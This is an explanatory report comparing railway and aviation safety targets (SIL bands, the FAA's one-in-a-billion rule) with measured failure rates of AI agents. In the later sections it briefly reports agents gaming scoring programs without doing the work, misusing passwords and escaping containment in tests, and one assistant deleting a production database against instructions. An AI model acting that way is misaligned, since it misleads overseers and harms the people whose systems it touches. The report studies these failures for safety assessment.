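Railway engineers use the hourly bands as tolerable hazard rates for each function. On the Copenhagen Metro, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) and train speed control are SIL 4, and door management is SIL 3. They translate SIL 4 as one failure every 100,000 years, which is near the strict end of the band. The highest rate the band allows is about one failure every 11,400 years.

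They note that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy and conclude that this is not enough to meet the required hazard rates. That is right, but the size of the gap depends on how often the hazard occurs. Suppose a train meets an obstacle on the track once in 1,000 hours and a camera system misses 1% of them. It then misses one obstacle per 100,000 hours, or $10^{-5}$ per hour, which is just outside SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, it would have to miss fewer than one obstacle in 100,000, a thousandfold improvement.

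A system can be highly accurate and still fail completely. If the camera takes one picture a second and the obstacle appears in ten of them, a system that always reports a clear track is right on 99.9997% of its pictures but never detects the obstacle. Missing an obstacle is also a dangerous error, whereas stopping the train for a shadow is a safe one.

Goldman and Tsotsos compare the SIL limits with the error rates of image classifiers, the best of which were wrong about 1% of the time on a standard test, even with five guesses per image. They point out that many classifier errors in a car would be harmless or caught by other systems. Still, they argue that a classifier that failed once in $10^8$ images would be unusable if the car could accept only one failure in $10^9$. At ten images a second, one error in $10^8$ images is one in about 2,800 hours, a rate 36 times the SIL 1 limit if every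 error is dangerous.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways use AI only outside safety-critical functions because of this gap and because models can fail in situations unlike their training data. For instance, AI helps predict when track equipment will need maintenance and find defects in wheels.

They propose closing the gap partly by defining an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system may run. In their example, a system inspects photographs of welds, and experts set limits on brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the piece may sit from its usual position (5 millimetres). Software can check each photograph against these limits before anyone relies on the result.

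An agent's operators can restrict its tools, languages and types of task, but they have no counterpart to the 30 degrees, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a customer's message is from the ones they tested. Khlaaf also recommends operational design domains for AI. She considers the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate without one, because the models have too many possible uses.

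Another of the railway proposals transfers badly to language. It relies on a mathematical guarantee, available for some image models, that no change to a picture below a certain size will alter the model's answer. That is useful against slight noise in the pixels, but adding one word such as "not" to a written instruction is a tiny change that ought to reverse what the agent does.

### What the new standards allow

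TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI in safety work: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. (A later section covers the guarding of agents.) ISO/IEC also offers an example of a finer scale, running from A to D, that depends on how much influence the AI has. Each level has a plausible counterpart among agents:

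| Usage level | Where the AI is | An agent that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | One that decides by itself to shut down the reactor |
| A2 | In the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | One that searches sensor records for signs of a failing sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only while people develop the safety system | One that drafts code for the shutdown computer |
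| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | One that adjusts the production rate |
| D | Outside, and isolated so that it can't affect the safety function | One that writes weekly reports from a copy of the data |

An agent at Level C can look harmless but still increase risk. ISO/IEC's example is an AI technique that changes how often a plant's safety system has to act. Suppose the agent that adjusts production pushes the reactor harder, so that the pressure rises too far once a year instead of once in ten years. The unchanged SIL 3 function, with a PFD of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, would allow one burst in 5,000 years, ten times the tolerable rate. To return to the tolerable rate, the company would need a PFD of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is SIL 4.

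The report also sorts AI technology into classes. Developers can build and review class I with the existing safety standards. Class II needs further methods, and for class III nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes and covers class I, but it covers class II only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. IEC adds that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. The chips running a class III model could therefore meet a SIL target for random failures even though the model itself could not.

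TS 22440 will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, and the series keeps the report's three uses. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a companion to the existing safety standards rather than a replacement. ISO/IEC recorded that voting on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, so at least that part still had further stages to pass before publication.

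The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed that part as in development. *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association (an industry group whose members help revise the standard), gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until then. The published text may differ from the 2025 draft, though IEC's 2026 summary still lists the clarification on AI classes among the changes. Otherwise, Part 1 mostly refers readers to other documents on AI.

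Large language models are unlikely to be class I. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin wrote that none of the people he knew working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to fulfil Part 3. Many of them were instead working on TS 22440, to set out how systems could use such networks if these were "encapsulated", or enclosed within other safeguards. This is one expert's account of his colleagues' views, but it is consistent with the mismatch between the standard's techniques and the way developers train models.

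Ladkin is equally firm about whether safety code written by a language model could satisfy IEC 61508, or its counterparts for cars and aircraft. His quick answer is "no", because Part 3 of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements and, he says, nobody would believe a model's claim to have fulfilled them all.

That is a good argument against handing the whole job to an agent, but it is weaker if engineers write the specification, use the agent to draft code, and then review and test the result themselves. The agent is then closer to a support tool, for which Part 3 has separate requirements. Documentation is also less of an obstacle than it was, since agents write it quickly. Independent checking is harder to achieve. The third edition sets minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and assessment, and a second agent built on the same model would be a doubtful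 choice for that role because it may miss the same errors as the first.

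## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion figure come from, and what does it apply to?

Aviation regulators treat software much as IEC 61508 does. They limit how often a system may fail, and they judge the software inside it by how carefully it was developed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains both parts in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for manufacturers of large aircraft. The circular includes the one-in-a-billion figure and describes one accepted method for showing that a design meets section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards, though manufacturers may use another.

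### How severity sets the limit

Engineers first list the failure conditions that each function of the aircraft could produce. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud, whatever combination of broken parts and mistakes caused it. They then sort the conditions by severity, and each severity class has its own probability limit.

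| Class | Effect | How often it may happen | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | One or more times in the life of each aircraft | Order of $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | Order of $10^{-5}$ or less |
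| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | Order of $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | More than one death, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | Order of $10^{-9}$ or less |

Failures with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, have no probability limit. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the FAA proposal that led to the current rule, defined a "small number" of fatal injuries as one. A failure condition that kills one passenger can therefore be classed as hazardous, while one that kills two is catastrophic and has a limit a hundred times stricter.

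The limits are only orders of magnitude. For the two strictest classes, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because data on how often components fail are rarely precise.

The rates are averaged over the whole flight, except for dangers that exist in only one phase. Suppose an automatic landing system has a five-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash on each ten-hour flight. Averaged over ten hours, that is $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which would pass. But the system can cause this crash only during landing, so the manufacturer has to divide by one hour instead, and $5 \times 10^{-9}$ is too high. An agent that works for ten hours and makes one payment needs the same treatment, because averaging over the other hours would understate the risk of paying the wrong person.

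### One accident per million hours, divided by a thousand

Early airworthiness codes specified how to build particular parts. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Such rules worked while systems were simple and mostly separate. In the early 1960s, automatic landing systems connected so many parts that regulators began to set safety objectives instead, and left designers to prove that they had met them. Concorde's even more complex systems sped up the change.

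According to the FAA, the British authority that helped certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that design hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All such hazards together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour.

The Concorde standard gave no separate number to each catastrophic failure condition. It required only that all of them together stay within $10^{-7}$, but checking this meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the authority found impractical. For its general airworthiness requirements, it assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

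$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

Vincent starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of those accidents, or four in ten million hours, involved aircraft systems. To improve on this, regulators set the objective at one in ten million. The two accounts agree on the one-tenth share, the 100 conditions and the result, but their starting accident rates differ by a factor of four. The one-in-a-billion figure is best understood as a policy choice, based on rough estimates of accident rates half a century ago and a round number of hazards.

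The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 with three classes instead of four, and added the fourth, hazardous, in 2024, which brought its rule into line with Europe's. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the whole method, which also includes backup systems and engineering judgement, but it can't show how much the number contributed.

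### What the figure doesn't promise

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to the chance of a single catastrophic failure condition occurring in an hour of flight, though people often take it as the chance that an airliner will crash in that hour. Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 100 million hours. A catastrophic condition exactly at the limit then has about a one-in-ten chance of occurring during the fleet's life. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, we would expect about ten catastrophic failures.

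Even that total would leave out most accidents, because the original estimate attributed nine in ten to other causes. The calculation also excludes some equipment failures, such as an engine breaking apart and throwing out fragments, which other rules cover. The FAA states that the values do not represent its goals or expectations for accident rates.

A manufacturer also can't satisfy the rule just by calculating a figure below $10^{-9}$. The FAA regards such a calculation as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". The condition must be one that nobody expects to occur in the life of any aircraft of the type, so the calculation isn't enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. For a fleet as large as the one above, this is stricter than the numerical target, since few people would say they didn't expect something with a one-in-ten chance to happen in any circumstances.

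The same principle would be useful for agents. If an operator calculated that its agent would delete a customer's database once in a billion tasks, and the agent deleted one in its first month, it would be sensible to conclude that the calculation was wrong.

Nobody observes a catastrophic failure rate this low directly, for reasons that the section on testing explains. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which are much higher and easier to measure. In the FAA's example, a catastrophe requires two failures, and the first can go unnoticed. The manufacturer keeps the chance that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000, and the other part fails once in a million hours:

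$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$$

To keep the chance of a hidden failure within 1 in 1,000, staff have to check for it often enough. A part that breaks once in a million hours needs a check every 1,000 hours.

The FAA tightened its rules on hidden failures partly because of a crash in 1991. A Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft on the ground. A short circuit then deployed the reverser in flight, and 223 people died.

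An agent's failures can stay hidden too. Suppose one agent backs up a database and another has permission to delete records. If the backups stop working, people might not notice until the second agent deletes something important. If the backups failed about once a year, staff would have to test them about every nine hours to meet the 1-in-1,000 criterion (8,760 hours divided by 1,000).

### The single-failure rule

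The multiplication above is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA also has an older and more basic requirement, fail-safe design. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and make sure the failure would not be catastrophic. The British authority left catastrophic conditions without individual numbers in the Concorde standard for the same reason. When it later introduced the $10^{-9}$ limit, it did not let manufacturers use the number to justify a design in which one failure could cause a catastrophe.

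Suppose an aircraft had a single hydraulic pump that failed once in ten billion hours, and losing it would cause a crash. The FAA would normally reject the design even though the pump's failure rate was ten times better than the numerical limit. Two pumps that each failed once in 50,000 hours could be acceptable. The chance of losing both in the same hour would be $(2 \times 10^{-5})^2 = 4 \times 10^{-10}$, if nothing could disable both at once.

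That condition is strict, because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This would be hard to show for two agents built on the same model.

The exceptions are narrow. A single failure may be acceptable if it could be catastrophic only in extremely remote conditions, or if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen. The FAA forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to make the second argument. Language models make mistakes in ordinary use, so nobody could make that argument for an agent.

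Suppose an agent alone controlled something that could bring down an aircraft, and tests somehow showed that it made a fatal mistake only once in a trillion hours. The engineers would still have to assume it would make one on the next flight. They would have to change the design so that something else prevented the crash, because raising the agent's success rate wouldn't remove that assumption.

An agent that only watches for rare events might face a lower requirement. The FAA's example is a cargo-hold fire protection system with no backup. Losing this system is dangerous only if there is also a fire, so a single failure that disables it can occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for major conditions. The software would still need a matching level of development assurance.

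### Software and pilots get no failure rate

Development assurance is confidence in complex software based on how rigorously it was developed and checked. Engineers can test a simple system in every state, but the FAA says this may be impossible or impractical for a complex one, so the agency accepts a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and code. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects.

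For software, the circular refers manufacturers to DO-178, whose current version is DO-178C. It has five levels, based on the failure condition the software could contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. The code tests that Levels C, B and A require closely match those that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Level A therefore does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. When engineers calculate the failure probability of a whole system, they use failure rates for the hardware and address the software through development assurance.

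This matters for the single-failure rule because the same program may run on all of an aircraft's supposedly independent computers, so one mistake could affect them all. The FAA distinguishes mistakes in development from failures of parts, and asks manufacturers to consider whether a mistake could disable several systems together. Development assurance can justify trust in conventional software because engineers can write down what each part should do and check that it does. They can't do this for a language model, because its developers train it on examples rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

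Safety analyses don't assign pilots a failure rate either, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. If a design depends on the crew responding to a warning, the manufacturer has to show that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. To do this, the manufacturer consults pilots and other specialists, and in complex cases it may need to run simulator or flight tests. If the warning is clear and the workload manageable, the analysis assumes that the crew responds correctly.

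An agent that took over some of a pilot's work couldn't rely on this assumption, because it would be one of the systems installed on the aircraft, which Section 25.1309 covers. Companies that have a person approve an agent's actions often treat the approval as a second safeguard. If they followed the FAA's approach, they would need evidence that the person can spot a bad action in the time available. A clerk who has to approve 400 refunds an hour has nine seconds for each, which is not a manageable workload.

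### Severity classes for an agent

The idea of setting stricter limits for worse failures carries over to agents easily. Suppose a pharmacy's agent handles 10,000 repeat prescriptions a month. The pharmacy could accept a minor failure in one request in 100 and then copy aviation's factor of 100 between classes:

| Class | Example | Permitted share of requests | At 10,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
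| Minor | A patient gets the same reminder twice | 1 in 100 | 100 a month |
| Major | A medicine arrives late and the patient misses some doses | 1 in 10,000 | One a month |
| Hazardous | One patient gets a dangerous dose | 1 in a million | One in about 8 years |
| Catastrophic | A wrong change to a shared record gives many patients a dangerous dose | 1 in 100 million | One in about 830 years |

The starting figure is made up, and the pharmacy would have its own reasons for choosing a different one. Aviation's factor of 100 was also a choice.

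The pharmacy can check the first two rows against its own records within months. For the last row, it would also need to apply the single-failure rule, so that no single mistake by the agent could change the doses of many patients. For instance, a separate program could block any change to the shared record until a pharmacist approved it.

To fill in such a table, the pharmacy has to know what the agent could do wrong. The FAA notes that even a system that is very complex inside can have failures that are easy to list. Its example is complicated software that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous near the ground. The software can fail in only three ways that matter. It can give a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting windshear.

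Similarly, an agent that can only send refunds can fail by sending one that nobody is owed, getting the amount wrong, or not sending one that is due. The possible failures of an agent with unrestricted access to a company's computers can't be listed this way, because it could do almost anything its permissions allow. A cautious engineer would classify it by the worst thing it could do. The company could move it to a lower class by removing permissions, without improving the model.

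The classification also has to stay up to date. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects it at least to check whether the existing safety assessment still applies. Vincent thinks this is not enough. He points out that there is no systematic process for checking that an assessment's assumptions stay valid over an aircraft's working life, and he would use operating data to keep re-examining them. Agents have a greater need for this, because a provider may change the model several times a year, whereas an aircraft type can stay in service for decades.

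### Certifying machine learning

Regulators have begun working out what could replace DO-178C's methods for machine learning, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed proposals. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that engineers break down a conventional system's requirements step by step until they have described all the behaviour of each part. A trained model's behaviour may be hard to describe fully in this way because it depends on the data and the training process.

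EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and training. Applicants would have to define precisely the conditions in which the system will work, and show that their data represent those conditions and that the model performs well on cases it has not seen. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to write these definitions, and proposes a table-based format.

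EASA also classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. At Level 0, it processes information without a link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention while it runs. Most agents that act on their own would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely somebody supervises them. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

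EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules on 10 November 2025, describing it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised learning (from labelled and unlabelled data respectively). EASA plans to extend it later to generative AI, which includes language models, so an agent based on a language model would fall outside this first proposal even if a person oversaw it. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also encourages "controlled experimentation" with AI in lower-risk areas.

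A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA did not list it among its recent work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that lasts until 2027.

EASA's technical guidance, which comes before the rules, has moved further. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules). Comments closed on 12 August. The announcement does not list language models among the additions, but in its September paper EASA included them, along with reinforcement learning, among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference that month.

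The FAA's 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of AI distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that continue to learn. It is a plan and does not give manufacturers a way to certify either kind. At EASA's August 2025 conference, an FAA representative and a member of a joint industry group of European and American standards bodies spoke about their work on AI. The 2024 circular still relies on DO-178 and similar documents for complex software.

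Companies are nevertheless testing language models in aviation. EASA (2025) reported that at the August 2025 conference, the Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, and Boeing presented an AI system for taxiing aircraft automatically. Both companies were working with EASA under contracts for exploring new technology, which are not approvals. The Lufthansa assistant would fit Level 1 if a person decides what to do with its suggestions.

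Agents may enter aviation more easily as tools that people use on the ground. EASA thinks a tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An agent that drafts maintenance schedules or aircraft software could avoid separate approval this way. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA would require evidence about the tool in proportion to the risk.

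## How far are measured agent success rates from these scales?

The most widely cited measurements of agent success come from METR, which gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent succeeds with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself may finish in twenty minutes, since the two hours indicate the task's difficulty.

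### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. It generally uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then tries each task six times. In some runs the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, so reviewers look for these runs and correct their scores. METR fits a curve to the success rates at different task lengths and finds the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

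In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that its tests can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the longest 50% horizon they can support is two working days. Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticizes forecasts built on METR's chart, gives the same model's 80% horizon as about four hours. Gaps of this size are normal. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

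METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The published horizons are rough too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much they depend on how long people took on the tasks. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

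The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for agents. An agent that fails 5% of tasks at both lengths fails 1.5 times per hour of human work on two-minute tasks, but only 0.1 times per hour on 30-minute tasks.

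METR has since moved to longer tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Agents continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

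### The half-life model

To compare any of this with an hourly target, an engineer needs a failure rate per hour. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, and any failure ruins the task. If it has an even chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

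$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from it:

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord checked the model against METR's early results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15. Ord judged that the model fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter, but he did not test the fit formally. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicted. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

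In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose parameter $k$ describes how the failure rate changes during a task. At $k = 1$ the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people.

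The curves differ little near the 50% horizon but a great deal at high success rates. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, they give these task lengths:

| Success rate required | Half-life model | METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon of four hours | Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds | 1 second |

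Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### Passing the same task several times

A user who gives an agent the same kind of job every week cares whether it will succeed every time. Researchers measure this as the chance that an agent passes a task $k$ times in a row. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each task, it would pass a task four times in a row about 6% of the time.

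Real agents are more consistent than that. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would pass about 35% of all the tasks four times in a row.

Passing a task six times out of six is weak evidence that an agent will keep passing it, since an agent that fails one run in ten would still pass all six more than half the time.

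Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría from METR's data. By this calculation, the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A 16-hour horizon would shrink to a little under seven hours.

Zhao uses this ratio to question whether failure rates really fall during a task. METR's curve compares different tasks, and mixing easy and hard ones can make a constant rate look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 100 hours. The overall success rate is then 75% for one-hour tasks, 47% for ten-hour tasks and 44% for twenty-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant for each type of task.

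Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If each task had its own failure rate that stayed constant throughout, passing a task four times would be as hard as passing a similar task four times as long, so the horizon for four passes would be four times shorter. The measured horizon is only about 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that one long task is harder than several short ones, as it would be if the failure rate rose during a task.

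None of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence showed a falling failure rate. METR's older data suggested a rising rate for the five best models, but in the newer data the result depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. The argument assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. The same numbers would appear if longer tasks were simply harder per minute. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and drafting, though Zhao reports checking the results.

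*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also found that the failure rate rises during a run. Its figures are hard to use, however, because it gives a mean reliability of 61% per step but projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, where the product rule would give 2%.

The evidence does not establish whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays the same during a task. The half-life model's constant rate is a reasonable middle assumption for a rough comparison, but not for estimating a 99.9% horizon.

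### From 16 hours to failures per hour

Under the half-life model, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{T_{50}} = \frac{0.693}{16\ \text{hours}} \approx 0.043 \text{ per hour}$$

or one failure in 23 hours of human-equivalent work. SIL 1 allows fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, so the agent's rate is about 4,300 times too high, or 3.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It is 43 million times aviation's $10^{-9}$, or 7.6 orders of magnitude. An error of 2.3 times in the horizon would change either gap by less than half an order.

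Results from real work are worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

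Naam used similar data to estimate 80% horizons on real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, adjusted upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert general capability scores into METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times longer.

The half-life formula turns each of these results into an hourly rate. The table uses tasks of three and six hours for OpenAI's two ranges.

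| Measurement | Success rate | Failures per hour of human-equivalent work | Orders of magnitude above SIL 1's limit | Orders of magnitude above $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | 50% at 16 hours | 0.043 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| OpenAI's longer research tasks | 35% at 6 hours | 0.17 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI's shorter research tasks | 46% at 3 hours | 0.26 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| OpenAI's work, as Naam adjusts it | 80% at 16 minutes | 0.84 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
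| Google's work, as Naam reads it | 80% at 9 minutes | 1.5 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

These rates are for agents doing AI research and engineering at the companies that build the agents. They are weak evidence of how reliably an agent would book travel or answer billing questions.

### What is wrong with the comparison

The hours in the table are human working hours, while SIL and aviation limits count hours the equipment is running. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent five times as fast would do five human hours of work in each running hour, so 0.043 failures per human hour would become about 0.22 per running hour, which widens the gap.

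The gap is narrower if we count only dangerous failures, as the safety limits do. An agent with 0.043 failures per hour would meet SIL 1's hourly limit if no more than about one failure in 4,300 were dangerous. To meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the share could be no more than about one in 43 million. An agent with few permissions could conceivably achieve the first share, but a benchmark score can't confirm it.

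The choice of tasks could move the gap either way. A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and a sensible employer would give it easier work. Suppose an agent copies fields from invoices and makes one mistake in 10,000 invoices, each of which would take a person three minutes. That is one mistake per 500 hours of human work, or 0.002 per hour, about one-twentieth of the rate in METR's tests.

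METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas employees rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A mistake in one problem doesn't affect the others. An agent can therefore work through short, separate jobs for months with many small failures, but it would almost certainly fail a single task of that length.

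### Tests that tempt an agent to do harm

Estimates of how often agents do something harmful mostly come from evaluations designed to provoke it. Testers set up situations where a forbidden action would help the agent finish its task, then count the runs in which the agent takes it. Rabanser and colleagues also score rule-breaking, multiplying its frequency by its severity.

Suppose an agent uses a password without permission in 5% of test runs. This is a probability per demand, where a demand is a situation that puts the password within reach. To convert it to an hourly rate, the agent's operator has to know how often such situations arise in deployment. If one arises every 10,000 hours, the agent misuses a password $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times per hour, which is within the SIL 1 band. If one arises every ten hours, the rate is $5 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour, or 500 times SIL 1's upper limit. The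 test can't measure how often these situations arise in deployment, because the testers create one in every run.

Safeguards also differ between tests and deployment. Pan and colleagues describe cyber evaluations in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems while the ordinary safeguards were weakened or off. Failure rates measured this way may be too high for a company that keeps its safeguards on. They may also be too low, because testers include only the opportunities for misbehavior they have thought of.

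Agents also do harm in real use. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Reports of such incidents rarely record how much the agent was used, so an operator that wants a dangerous-failure rate has to log its own agent's hours and harmful actions.

### How long would the gap take to close?

METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. Under the half-life model, each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate. At that rate, closing a gap of 7.6 orders of magnitude would take about 25 halvings, or eight and a half years, so an agent starting from spring 2026 would reach $10^{-9}$ failures per human hour in late 2034. It would reach SIL 1's limit after 12 halvings, in 2030.

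Other plausible halving times and starting points give very different answers:

| Starting rate per human hour | Time to halve | Years to $10^{-5}$ | Years to $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 (METR's tests) | 2.1 months | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.043 (METR's tests) | 4 months | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.043 (METR's tests) | 7 months | 7.0 | 14.8 |
| 0.26 (OpenAI's shorter research tasks) | 7.6 months | 9.3 | 17.7 |

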